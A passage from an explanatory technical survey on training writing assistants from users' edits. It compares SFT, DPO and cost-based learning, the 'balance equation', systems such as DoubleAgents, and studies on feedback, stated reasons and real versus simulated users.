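To learn from cost, the developer trains a second model, f, to predict how much editing a draft will need. The writing model then learns to minimize the average, over the texts it writes, of:

> f(x, y) + β log[π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)]

The second term penalizes moving away from the original model. All that f learns from the manager's revision is that the draft cost 9.

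| Use of the edit | What the developer assumes | What training ignores |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The revised text is what the system should have written | The words the user rejected |
| DPO | The revised text is better than the draft | Whether the revised text is good, and every draft the user left unchanged |
| Cost | The more a user changes, the worse the draft | Which words the user changed, and to what |

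A cost model will be unreliable for drafts unlike those in the log. Misra and colleagues therefore analyze a pessimistic version, which gives each draft the highest cost that any cost model consistent with the log would predict. That maximum is impractical to compute in general. They did not run the cost-based method because it was hard to implement, so their case for it is purely theoretical.

### The balance equation

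DPO usually learns from two texts that a model wrote independently, one of which a person then chose. In an edit log, the user produced the second text by altering the first. Misra and colleagues justify using DPO anyway with an assumption about users that they call the balance equation:

> q(y′|x, y) ÷ q(y|x, y′) = π*(y′|x) ÷ π*(y|x)

On the left, q(y′|x, y) is the probability that a user who receives draft y turns it into y′, and q(y|x, y′) is the probability of the reverse edit. On the right, π* is the ideal model. If the ideal model is four times as likely to write the heating sentence without its opening as with it, users must be four times as likely to cut the opening as to add it.

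The ideal model keeps editing low without moving too far from the original:

> π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(−c(x, y) ÷ β)

The cost c(x, y) is the edit distance that draft y would need on average.

From these two formulas we can work out how often the revised text should win. Two texts can end up in the log as a pair in two ways: the system drafts y and the user turns it into y′, or the system drafts y′ and the user turns it into y. The odds that y′ is the revised one are therefore:

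> [π_ref(y|x) × q(y′|x, y)] ÷ [π_ref(y′|x) × q(y|x, y′)]

The balance equation lets us replace the ratio of the two q terms with π*(y′|x) ÷ π*(y|x). Substituting the formula for π* cancels both π_ref terms and leaves exp((c(x, y) − c(x, y′)) ÷ β). As a probability, this is:

> P(y′ wins) = σ((c(x, y) − c(x, y′)) ÷ β)

The more editing the draft needs compared with the revised text, the more reliably the revised text is preferred. DPO assumes this kind of relationship.

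The paper's formula for this result doesn't divide by β, so it is correct only if β is 1. Suppose the draft needs 0.2 more editing than the revised text, as a share of its length, and β is 0.1. The revised text should win 88% of the time, but the formula without β gives 55%. The omission also matters for training because the DPO objective multiplies by its own β. If the win rates follow the formula with the division and the developer also sets DPO's β to 0.1, the trained model's log probabilities will differ from the original model's by ten times as much as the ideal model's do.

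The balance equation also requires users to sometimes make a text worse. Misra and colleagues give an example of a user who satisfies the equation for a suitable β. One of N possible texts is the best, and the user picks it with probability γ and otherwise picks any of the N at random. With three texts and γ at 0.5, a user who starts with a worse text changes it to the best one with probability 0.67, but a user who starts with the best text replaces it with a worse one a third of the time.

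### Two managers who test the equation

Suppose a manager reads drafts on a phone and only makes quick deletions. They often cut "We are thrilled to announce that" but never add it to an email that lacks it, so the left side of the equation divides by zero. The right side can match it only if the ideal model never writes the opening, which would require an infinite edit cost for six words.

Allowing a few insertions avoids the division by zero but not the underlying problem. If the manager cuts the opening with probability 0.6 and adds it with probability 0.001, the ratio is 600. The same manager might like a friendly closing line in every email, but type one into only 2% of the emails without it and delete it from 1% of those that have it, for a ratio of 2. Under the equation, the first preference is far stronger than the second, although the manager may care more about the closing line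 but find typing on a phone tedious.

Training the model to minimize edit distance would work even worse with this manager. Someone who only deletes can't change an empty email, so its edit distance is always 0. Only the penalty for moving away from the original model would stop the system from sending blank drafts.

The balance equation can hold exactly for a manager who corrects facts that are missing from the context, but that does not help much. Suppose the notes for many emails give a bare figure such as 40%, and the manager learns by phone whether it is a maximum or an average. It is a maximum in 30% of cases, and the manager then adds "up to" if the draft lacks it. It is an average in the other 70%, and the manager then deletes "up to" if the draft has it. The ratio is 3 to 7, so the ideal model includes "up to" in 30% of these emails. If the original model was equally likely to write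 either version, all the formulas agree with β at about 0.94.

But the ideal model's input, x, doesn't include what the installer said, so the model includes "up to" in a random 30% of the emails. This matches the facts in only 58% of them (0.3² + 0.7²). Always leaving "up to" out would be right in 70%. Training on more edits would not improve either figure, because x would still lack the information that separates the two cases.

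A developer could hardly check the equation against a log. The check would require edits in both directions between the same two texts in the same context, and a system seldom writes exactly the text that a user once produced.

### What each method needs

Misra and colleagues prove three theorems about how many edits are enough to bring each method close to the ideal model.

With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), more edits reduce the error only up to a point. The remaining error depends on γ, the lowest probability, across all drafts, that the user turns a draft into the best text in one revision. If γ is 0.3, the revised texts may still be up to 70% as far from the ideal as the drafts were, and a model that imitates them perfectly will be just as far from it.

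If the balance equation holds, DPO has no such limit, whatever the size of γ. It does need a log whose pairs cover the kinds of text that the trained model might write, and it needs more edits when the coverage is worse.

Learning from cost does not need the balance equation. It works best when the original model writes near-ideal texts fairly often and the cost is easy to predict, for example from a few features of the draft.

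These results show how many edits are enough, but not the minimum needed, so they can't prove that one method will work better than another on a particular log.

### Strong and weak users

To test the theory, Misra and colleagues used simulated users and tasks adapted from PRELUDE. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the drafts and was later trained, while a larger one, Qwen3 32B, played the user. A *strong* user revises each draft to meet all of their preferences for that kind of text, while a *weak* user considers only some of them, chosen at random each time. The same ideal text would satisfy both users, but the weak user's revisions are less likely to reach it.

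The researchers collected 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails with each kind of user. They tested every trained model on 200 new texts with a strong user, and repeated this three times. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. The two values for the untrained model on each task should differ only by chance, because it was not trained with any user.

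| Method | Summaries, strong training user | Summaries, weak training user | Emails, strong training user | Emails, weak training user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO objectives combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

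The SFT results matched the theory's predictions. On summaries, training on strong users' edits reduced editing by more than 40%, while training on weak users' edits barely reduced it.

The evidence that DPO works better than SFT with weak users is less solid. On summaries, DPO scored 0.83 and SFT 0.93, but the SFT score had a standard deviation of 0.19 between runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the test user instead, SFT scored 0.77 and DPO 0.78. On emails, DPO did better with both test users.

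The theory doesn't explain why DPO trained on strong users made summaries worse than no training. The researchers found that models trained with DPO, alone or in the combined objective, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. For every method, they cut off such repetition before measuring the edits. Repetition alone can't account for a score above 1, because deleting a whole draft scores exactly 1. The user must also have replaced some drafts with longer texts.

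Combining the two objectives worked best on summaries by a wide margin, but on emails with a weak training user it did no better than the untrained model. Misra and colleagues suggest they may have weighted the objectives badly. They chose the weight based on how well the model predicted other edits in the log, which doesn't necessarily match how much users edit its drafts later.

Even the combined model sometimes applied a preference to the wrong kind of text. It wrote questions and answers for a user who wanted foreshadowing and emojis, and plain prose for one who wanted questions and answers. Neither SFT nor DPO specifies where a preference applies, so the model has to infer this from the contexts in the log.

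### Choosing a model by its edit costs

No method was best in every column, and a developer may not know in advance which kind of user they have. Misra and colleagues therefore kept all three trained models and let later edits decide among them. They used a *bandit* algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the result of each choice. It tries each model once, then uses the one with the lowest score:

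> average edit distance so far − α × √(ln t ÷ N)

Here t is the number of the current round, N is the number of times the system has used that model, and α sets how much to favour models with few trials. Suppose model A has averaged 40 tokens of edits over 12 emails and model B has averaged 50 over three. With α at 30, A scores 25.6 and B scores 21.2, so the system tries B again because its score is lower. If the next two emails also need 50 tokens of edits each, the system returns to A.

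In all four columns of the table, at least one of the three models did better alone than the bandit, because the bandit spent some rounds on worse models. The benefit of the bandit is that it protects against a bad choice of model. The researchers measured how far each method fell behind the best one in its worst column. The gap was 0.58 for SFT, 0.87 for DPO, 0.161 for the combined objective and 0.159 for the bandit. The last two are too close to tell apart with three runs.

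Like training, the bandit doesn't identify the reasons for edits. If the manager has a busy week and sends everything unedited, whichever model wrote that week's drafts will look better. The bandit also keeps only one average per model, so it can't learn that one model suits emails to tenants and another suits letters to contractors.

### What a partial edit seems to approve

An incomplete revision can mislead a model, as in the weak user's log. Suppose a user has four preferences, each draft violates all of them, and the user fixes two at random each time. Every revised text then still violates two preferences. SFT makes every word of these texts more likely, including the parts the user ignored, so a model that imitates them well will also satisfy only about half of the preferences.

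Eleven of the fourteen words in the manager's heating sentence also come straight from the draft. SFT treats "will cut" as the manager's choice, though the manager may not have looked at it. Learning from edit cost has a similar effect, because a draft gets a low cost when the user fixes only one of its flaws.

The untouched words appear in both texts of a preference pair, so their effects on the DPO objective largely cancel, and DPO is less likely to treat them as approved. Across many of the weak user's pairs, each of the four preferences also shows up as an improvement, so a model trained with DPO can in principle satisfy them more fully than any text the user wrote. But it may also overshoot. If a manager always shortens 200-word drafts to 150 words and would ideally like 100, SFT trains the model toward 150, while DPO may push it below 100.

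Post-edits, the corrections translators make to machine translations, offer a test on real edits. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 9,290 English–Russian translations that professionals had checked, leaving 57% unchanged. DPO can't learn from an unchanged draft, but SFT treats it as a correct answer.

The researchers replaced DPO with a variant that aims for a fixed gap between the original and corrected texts, because the corrected text is always the preferred one. On an automatic quality measure with a maximum of 100, the untrained model scored 85.50, the variant alone 89.65 and SFT alone 95.29. SFT followed by both objectives together scored 95.85, slightly higher than the translators' corrected texts.

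Berger and colleagues explain that preference training only reorders the texts a model might write. If the model is unlikely to write either the draft or the corrected text, it can learn to rank them correctly and still be unlikely to write either. Before training, the model often translated its instructions into Russian instead of the source text, so it first needed supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to make proper translations likely.

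Imitating corrected texts is less useful if the model's own writing is already better. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Amazon, where translators had corrected the output of older systems. The translators fixed particular faults but kept much of the old wording, so a newer model's translations were usually better overall. The corrections still contained useful information, such as the company's preference for conversational Hindi over formal vocabulary.

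The researchers trained a newer model on about 24,000 of these corrections and had another language model check each translation for seven kinds of fault. SFT raised the share of translations that passed every check by 1.8 percentage points, improving fluency but making terminology worse. DPO made no measurable difference.

Their own method raised the share by 14.9 points. It tends to lower the probability of both the correction and the old draft, but it lowers the draft's more. It also discourages any drop in the probability of the new model's own translations and limits how far each word's probabilities can shift. The model thus learns the direction of the translators' changes without copying their corrections. Professional translators found a gain of 13.8 points on a smaller sample, although accuracy fell by 3.5 points.

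Misra and colleagues analyze another remedy for partial edits, in which the developer trains on the revised texts, deploys the new model, collects edits of its drafts and trains again. Under their assumptions, and ignoring errors from limited data, each round leaves at most 1 − γ of the gap to the ideal. With γ at 0.3, at most about 8% would remain after seven rounds. They did not test this procedure. It also depends on users eventually fixing every flaw, but a manager who never minds "will cut" enough to change it will keep approving it.

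### Style and fact in one preference pair

The manager's two versions of the heating sentence differ in length, tone and strength of claim. In a preference pair, all of these differences count in favour of the revised text.

A developer could split the revision into two pairs. One would contain the draft and the draft without its opening, and the other would contain that shortened sentence with and without "up to". CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) built pairs like these in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Annotators marked passages they disliked in 277 answers from a language model, and the model rewrote one passage at a time, which gave 1,303 steps.

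Training on single steps produced a better model than training on people's choices between two separate answers. It was only slightly better than training on pairs of original answers and their final versions, and that difference was not statistically significant. DPO training could fail completely on texts this similar, so the researchers used a variant designed for them. CH-Wang and colleagues doubt that every step is an improvement, because a half-revised text can be inconsistent. The manager, for example, never approved the shortened sentence without "up to". Splitting the manager's revision into steps would separate the change in tone from the change to the claim about savings, but it would not show whether the second change was a correction or a habit of caution.

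Across a whole log, DPO can learn any feature that differs systematically between the better and worse texts, even if it has nothing to do with why they are better. According to *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), earlier theoretical work identified two causes. An irrelevant feature may be more common in the better texts, or it may tend to occur alongside something that improves them. One remedy is to add "ties", pairs of equally good texts that differ only in the irrelevant feature.

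Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, measured how large this problem can be, using 52,582 synthetic pairs rather than user edits. They wanted a model to answer questions about a set of stories it had trained on. In each pair, the better text was a reference answer and the worse one was the model's own answer to the same question. Only about a third of the model's answers were factually wrong. The rest agreed with the reference answer on the facts and differed in wording, length or format. Ordinary DPO made these correct answers less likely too.

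Their remedy has three steps:

1. A language model judges whether the worse text in each pair is factually wrong.
2. If it is wrong, training proceeds as usual. If it is correct, training reverses the pair and favours the model's own answer.
3. The reversed pairs receive a weight of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a factual error.

When p is 0.33, the weight is about 0.49. In every 100 pairs, 33 push the model towards the style of the reference answers with a weight of 1, and 67 push it away with a weight of 0.49. Each side adds up to about 33, so the pushes on style cancel, while those from the factual errors remain. Removing the 67 correct answers would not cancel the pushes on style, because the other 33 pairs would still teach style along with facts.

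The best version of the model answered 59.2% of multiple-choice questions about the stories correctly, compared with 56.2% before this stage. Ordinary DPO reached at most 56.5%. A method that corrected only for length reached 57.3%, so length was only part of the problem. In another test, about facts that change over time, 85% of the pairs differed only in style. Ordinary DPO reduced accuracy from 89% to 74%, while the new method raised it to 98%.

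The pushes cancel only if the style difference is about the same in every pair. This was plausible because the reference answers followed a template and one model wrote all the others. Even then, they cancel only on average and at the start of training. Yamamoto and Kawahara add that their method does not remove the effect of a style that tends to accompany correct answers.

The two-thirds estimate also depends on what the judge could see. On the multiple-choice half of the pairs, a judge given only the question and the two answers marked about 89% of the model's answers correct. When it could also read the story and used stricter criteria, it marked about 67% correct. A judge of the manager's edits would have the same difficulty with "up to" if it could not see the notes.

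User edits would also need a different remedy, because style is often what the developer wants to learn. If the manager had only deleted the opening, "We are thrilled to announce that", the judge would find no factual difference and training would reverse the pair, so the model would learn to write the deleted phrase.

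## Sorting edits by type and asking users for reasons

Developers can also sort edits before a system learns from them, so that changes of style affect later drafts but changes of fact don't. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that works this way when it plans and sends emails for seminar organizers.

### How DoubleAgents learns from edits

In the paper's walkthrough, a student called Lee has to fit four speakers into four dates. Each simulated day, the system goes through these steps:

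1. A language model summarizes the progress so far and picks the rules that apply, such as when to follow up with someone who hasn't replied. Lee can read and change these rules.
2. The model proposes a plan, such as which speakers to email, and Lee approves or edits it.
3. A second model drafts the emails, which Lee can also edit.
4. If Lee edits anything, the second model compares the two versions and writes a short summary of what he changed and in what situation.
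5. The system stores the summary. Summaries of edits to plans go into the prompts for later plans, and summaries of edits to emails go into the prompts for later emails.

At step 4, the prompt for email edits requires the model to first decide whether the edits concern format and style. If they don't, the model reports that there is nothing to learn. The prompt's example of content to ignore is specific dates. The prompt for plan edits has no such filter. It requires the model to describe whom or what the user added or removed, with relevant background. Both prompts include the instruction "Do not infer motives."

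CIPHER prompts a model to infer the user's preferences from an edit. DoubleAgents prompts a model only to describe the edit, for example that the user changed "Best regards," to "Thanks," when first writing to Jack about his available dates. The drafting model judges the edit's reason and scope later, when it has a new email to write and can still use the recorded circumstances of the old edit. Its prompt reminds it to "be smart" about whether the edit applies to the new recipient, but it doesn't tell the user what it decides.

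The filter works well when content and style are easy to separate. For example, in one invitation Lee corrects an inconsistent date format and adds that his adviser recommended the speaker. The next invitation should use the same date format, and in the walkthrough it does. But it should mention a recommendation only if the adviser recommended that speaker too.

### "Up to 40%" is both content and style

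The words "up to" change both what the heating sentence claims and how cautious it sounds, so a model could put the edit in either category. If the model labels it content, the system learns nothing. That is the right result for the laundry email if 40% was a maximum, but a manager who prefers cautious claims will have to add "up to" every time. If the model labels it style, the system records that the manager added "up to" before a savings figure, and the laundry email may wrongly say "up to 30%". The model can't sort the edit correctly without the manager's reason for making it.

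Discarding a factual correction also causes a problem, because the next email about the heating should include "up to 40%". DoubleAgents partly avoids this problem by showing the drafting model earlier emails to the same person. A more general solution would be to record factual corrections separately, along with their subjects.

The filter could make the opposite mistake with the manager's other edit. Deleting "We are thrilled to announce that" looks like a change of style, so the system would learn from it even if the manager cut the phrase because the tenants had already heard the news. A filter that sorts edits by the changed wording can mistake an edit made for a factual reason for a purely stylistic one. Even trained readers often disagree about how to label such edits.

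### A true description that suggests a reason

The prompt for plan edits includes a model answer that summarizes a change to a plan for contacting speakers. In it, the user has taken Tracy and Jack off the list, and the people who remain include two faculty members, Tanya and Adam.

This summary could be accurate and still mislead. Readers generally assume that a detail is included because it matters, so the mention of faculty suggests that the user removed Tracy and Jack because they weren't faculty, even though the summary doesn't give their roles. But Tracy may be on leave, and Jack may have already declined in person. The next time the system plans whom to invite, the planning model will read this summary and may leave out the students.

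The instruction not to infer motives doesn't prevent this, because the same prompt requires relevant background. To decide which background is relevant, a model needs some idea of why the user made the change.

The people a user removes from a plan will nearly always have something in common, so a model that looks for a pattern will usually find one. Suppose a plan lists three faculty members and three students, and the user removes two people for reasons unrelated to position. There is a 40% chance that both are faculty or both are students. If the model also knows four other characteristics, each splitting the six people evenly, and all five are independent, there is a 92% chance that the two share a group on at least one of them (1 − 0.6⁵). Recording the same details about everyone, removed or kept, would at least let a later model check whether the pattern holds. For example, if the user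 also kept a student, "faculty only" would be a poor explanation.

### Two days with ten users

Long and colleagues asked ten people from their university to schedule seminars with simulated speakers on two consecutive days. Participants rated their reliance on the system at 4.90 out of 7 after the first day and 5.75 after the second (p = .02). Their effort ratings fell from 3.20 to 1.88, a change just short of statistical significance (p = .054). By the end, they were very comfortable letting the system draft emails (about 6.8 out of 7) but much less comfortable letting it send them without approval (about 4.3).

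One participant said the system had picked up their greetings, closings and phrasing, so they had edited less on the second day. But the participants had also written rules, adjusted email templates and become familiar with the system. No comparison group used the system without the edit summaries, so the study can't show how much the summaries helped. Separate technical tests covered how well the system chose rules and spotted unusual requests, but not whether its edit summaries were accurate.

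Two organizers then used the system to arrange three real events over periods of 4 to 12 days. They found it useful, but had to keep adjusting the rules and the tone of the emails as real speakers behaved in ways the organizers had not seen in the simulation.

### Edits that follow written feedback

Researchers can collect the reason for an edit first and then ask someone to make the edit, so they don't have to guess the reason afterward. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this with more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. One group wrote comments of two to ten sentences on how helpful a language model's answer was, and a different group then edited the answers to follow those comments. The dataset has comments on 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461, with an average of 2.3 comments per edit.

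Even here, the link between comment and edit is partly a guess, because the researchers didn't record which comments each editor had acted on. They had a language model compare each comment with the editor's own summary of the changes, and dropped comments the summary didn't seem to address.

Early in the project, many editors ignored the comments and changed what they thought needed changing. The researchers had some of these answers edited again according to the comments, then made preference pairs in which the first edit was the worse text. This part of the collection covers 3,274 answers and also includes pairs in which the worse text is the unedited answer.

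Wang and colleagues inspected some of the disagreements and found that the commenters were right much more often than the editors. They suspect that editors avoided problems that would take a lot of work to fix. Edits based on the editor's own view shortened answers by an average of 122 characters, while those that followed the comments lengthened them by 33.

Treating the editor's own view as a mistake makes sense for training a model to carry out requested changes, but the labels should be reversed for learning a user's preferences. A manager who revises an email to tenants is acting on their own view, which the system should learn. The difference in length is still a useful warning, since it suggests that people sometimes delete text because deleting is easy.

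To test whether the comments were useful for training, the researchers also trained two editing models on the same edits, one with the comments and one without. During testing, another model supplied the comments. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests, answers scored 85.0 before editing, 86.4 after editing with comments and 84.5 after editing without them. The margins of error were about 1.5 points, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance. On the easier requests in AlpacaEval, the model without comments scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4. Reasons therefore seem to help most when the right change isn't obvious, though this is one comparison between two models.

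### How much a stated reason helps, and whether a judge can tell

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reported that chat users' comments on a bad answer are a noisy guide to improving it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such feedback is useful but that the usual way of measuring improvement hides its value.

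The researchers took answers to 500 hard requests, mostly about code and mathematics, and had a model write four faulty versions of each, 2,000 in total. Each version had one type of error, such as leaving out an essential step or reversing cause and effect. Two models, the larger Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised each faulty answer with and without a short message explaining how to fix it. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each revision fixed the problem.

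The third model also compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column below is limited to cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, so that revision was the right choice.

| Reviser and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, introduced errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
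| Qwen3-8B, introduced errors | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real feedback | 70% | 89% | 34.0% of 215 |
| Qwen3-8B, real feedback | 26% | 53% | 54.0% of 274 |

(For Qwen3-8B with introduced errors, the paper's main text gives 42.7% and 77.9% instead of the figures in its tables.)

Feedback helped both models, the smaller one more. But across all the real cases, the judge preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revisions without feedback 55.4% of the time and those with feedback 32.5% of the time. The rest were ties.

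Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to a preference for style. They had a model classify Gemini's revisions in the cases where only feedback led to a fix. With feedback, a larger share of the improvements concerned content (facts, completeness and logic) and a smaller share concerned tone, length or formatting. Part of this shift was inevitable, because every introduced error concerned content and the feedback pointed it out. A second experiment supports the explanation better. The researchers revised the unfixed answers again, once with feedback and once without. In the 123 cases where only the version with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose that version only 34.2% of the time.

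The figures for real conversations are less certain. A person's judgments of whether a revision had fixed the problem matched the model's well for the introduced errors (Cohen's kappa 0.81) but poorly for real feedback (0.24).

The researchers also removed any real feedback that would not apply to everyone who asked the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the filter treats that feedback as personal and removes it. The filter kept 47.9% of the feedback, but a developer who wants to learn one user's preferences might want much of what it removed.

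Suppose a developer asks the manager to explain edits and then has a model judge whether the next drafts are better. If the manager has explained that 40% is the installer's maximum, the next draft will contain "up to 40%". A judge without information about the phone call has no basis for preferring this to a more polished sentence with a plain "40%", so the developer may conclude that asking didn't help.

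### Suggested reasons that people can correct

A system can also guess and let the user correct it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method for this that learns from choices between two options.

Two films differ in thousands of ways, so a choice between them says little about what mattered. The method narrows this down to a few factors with names:

1. A language model reads many pairs of options and lists reasons for choosing each one.
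2. It groups the reasons into a small number of factors, such as "emotional depth" and "humor intensity" for films.
3. It compares options on each factor, and these comparisons give every option a score.
4. Another model has already turned each option into 4,096 numbers that represent its content. The program finds the combination of these numbers that best predicts each score.

The system can then describe the difference between two options with ten numbers, u, instead of 4,096. It assumes that a person chooses the first option with probability σ(θ·u), where θ is a list of ten weights that show how much the person cares about each factor. To find the weights, it minimizes:

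> −Σ log P(choice) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is large if the weights explain the person's choices badly, and the second keeps the weights small. The third uses the reasons people give. After each choice, the system suggests how the person feels about the three factors on which the options differed most, and the person can correct the suggestion. θ̄ is the average of these answers, and μ sets how much they count, with 0 meaning they are ignored.

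Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two experiments whose hypotheses they had published in advance. In one, 450 people judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Everyone made 20 choices. Some people saw no suggested reasons, some could confirm or remove each suggestion, and some could adjust each one on a five-level scale, which ran from "skip" to "love" for films.

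For people who saw no suggestions, the researchers compared the ten named factors with ten random combinations of the 4,096 numbers. For the others, they used the named factors in both cases and compared using the answers with using the choices alone. The effect size (d) is the average gain in accuracy divided by how much that gain varied between people. The last two columns show how strongly participants favoured the fuller method's summary of their preferences and its predictions, where 0 means no preference.

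| Group | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | d | Summary | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas: no suggestions | +8.1 | – | – | +1.46 |
| Dilemmas: confirm or remove | +4.5 | 0.39 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas: five levels | +2.3 | 0.17 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films: no suggestions | +6.8 | – | – | +2.17 |
| Films: confirm or remove | −0.7 | −0.08 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films: five levels | +2.6 | 0.24 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

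Every result except the −0.7 was statistically significant. A short list of sensible factors clearly helped, although random combinations are an easy baseline. The named factors also did at least as well as a harder baseline, the ten combinations that capture the most variation between options.

The extra gain from people's answers was smaller. Each person responded to 60 suggestions, and in the most successful group the answers led to about one more correct prediction in every 22. The answers helped most after the first few choices, and the model that used only choices caught up later.

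Participants in these experiments chose between options rather than editing text. A developer could treat the manager's draft and revised text as two options and suggest that the manager likes short emails, a plain tone and cautious claims. The manager could then mark length as "indifferent", which would separate two reasons that explain the deletion equally well. But participants could respond only to the listed factors. If the list covered only style, a manager who knew that 40% was a maximum could reject "cautious claims" but couldn't give the real reason. The system would then avoid inferring a false preference but wouldn't learn that 40% was a maximum.

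### Agreeing with a suggestion

People who could confirm or remove suggestions about films clearly preferred the summaries that used their answers, but those answers didn't improve the predictions. This may be because people accept plausible statements about themselves too easily, then like a summary that repeats them. Balepur and colleagues found that models can write a plausible persona for either of two opposite choices, which makes this a serious risk.

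The comparison isn't exact, however. The summaries came from the settings used during the experiment, which gave participants' answers a lot of weight. The researchers calculated the accuracy figures afterwards with settings tuned on other participants, and these usually gave the answers less weight. Some participants may also have liked the summaries because they were clear.

A system can reduce the risk by asking users to choose between possible reasons. Suppose caution and a factual correction are equally likely reasons for adding "up to", and the system asks, "Do you prefer cautious figures?" If 90% of managers who prefer them say yes, and 60% of managers who were correcting a fact also say yes because it sounds harmless, a yes raises the probability of caution only from 50% to 60%. If the system instead asks whether 40% was the maximum or the manager generally prefers cautious figures,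 and 90% of managers in each group pick the right answer, choosing caution raises that probability to 90%.

### Whether people know their own reasons

Users can be wrong about why they made an edit, even when they answer carefully. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by picking a plausible cause, much as an observer would. If they are right, the manager's explanation for cutting "thrilled" could be little more accurate than a stranger's guess.

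In a 1978 reply to Nisbett and Wilson, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out that participants in many of the experiments could not see the influence they were asked about, because it appeared only when researchers compared different groups. They argued for studying when people can report their reasons accurately instead of whether they can. Nisbett and Wilson had accepted that people know more than observers do about their own past, feelings and plans.

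The wording of a question therefore matters. "Why did you cut this?" is about the cause of a decision the manager may have made in a second. "Is 40% the maximum?" concerns something the installer told the manager, who can check it. "Should emails to tenants leave out phrases like this?" is about future emails, so the manager can answer without knowing what bothered them about this one. That answer can also be wrong, since Lai and colleagues found that people misjudge when they want help with writing, but the manager can change it after seeing a draft.

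### When a question is worth its cost

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change a later draft and the improvement saves more trouble than the question causes. Suppose caution and a factual correction are again equally likely, and every later email gives a measured average. If the system leaves out "up to" when the manager wants it, the manager takes 3 seconds to add it. If the system wrongly includes it, fixing the mistake takes an average of 20 seconds, because the manager sometimes misses it and has to send a correction. The system should include "up to" only if it is at least 87% sure that the manager prefers caution (20 ÷ 23).

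A yes to the yes-or-no question would bring the probability to only 60%, which is too low for the system to include "up to". The draft would be the same whatever the manager answered, so the question would only annoy them. The question with two alternatives can change the draft, and it would lower the expected time lost per email from 1.5 seconds to 1.15. If answering takes 5 seconds, the question makes up for that time after 15 emails, or after only four if managers always answer correctly.

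Often the system can find out without asking. If the manager's notes list the heating savings as "at most 40%", the system doesn't need to ask. If the next email includes a measured average, the system can leave out "up to" and see whether the manager adds it. If a manager writes only two such emails a year, even a good question may never be worth the interruption.

A short explanation from the manager can be enough. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B fixed 49.2% of the introduced errors without feedback, 59.5% when told only that the answer was wrong, 65.9% when the feedback identified the problem, and 80.8% when it included the solution. An edit already contains the solution for the present text, so the most useful thing the manager can add is usually whether the change applies elsewhere.

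Questions are easier to justify before actions that are hard to undo. DoubleAgents prompts Lee for a decision when a speaker's request falls outside its rules, and participants valued these interruptions. In a test with 100 messages generated by a model, the system was correct about whether to ask in 93% of cases when it was given the rules and 79% when it was given only a basic instruction.

In the walkthrough, a professor asks to speak by Zoom. Lee answers, "Zoom is allowed," and the system turns this into a rule for any speaker who asks. But Lee may have been making an exception for someone he was keen to invite. The system asked him what to do but not how widely his answer applied. Unless he notices the new rule and changes it, the next student who asks will get the same permission.

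## How real people's edits differ from simulated ones

Most of the evidence for CIPHER, PROSE and the methods for training on edits comes from simulated users. To test whether these results carry over to people, Gröner and Chiou gave a similar task to both real users and GPT-4o. Methods that learned quickly from GPT-4o's edits improved little or not at all with people's edits.

### One task, two kinds of user

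The task was to revise summaries of Wikipedia articles for a particular audience. In the simulation, GPT-4o wrote the summaries and played the user. As in CIPHER's tests, the simulated user first judged whether a summary suited the audience and revised it only if it didn't. Each simulated user worked through 20 articles for one of four audiences.

The researchers compared three ways of writing the summaries: one didn't learn from the user's revisions, one added the user's last five revisions to the prompt as examples, and one kept a list of preferences that GPT-4o updated after every revision. Unlike CIPHER, these methods didn't have to infer which preference applied, because each user had the same audience throughout.

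For the human version, the researchers recruited 76 adults in the United States, most of them through a website that pays research participants. Of the 64 who finished, the researchers excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged. The remaining 30 each received 10 summaries to revise, either for children watching television or for busy managers. Unlike the simulated user, they could read the original article, and the researchers asked them not to take too long.

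| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of summaries revised for children | 157 tokens | 88 tokens |
| Variety of words in them (different words ÷ all words) | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Reading ease (Flesch score, higher is easier) | 76.8 | 63.6 |
| Past edits as examples | Better than no learning after one edit, then no further gain | No significant improvement |
| List of preferences | Better than no learning after one edit, then no further gain | Significant improvement, but from doubtful data |

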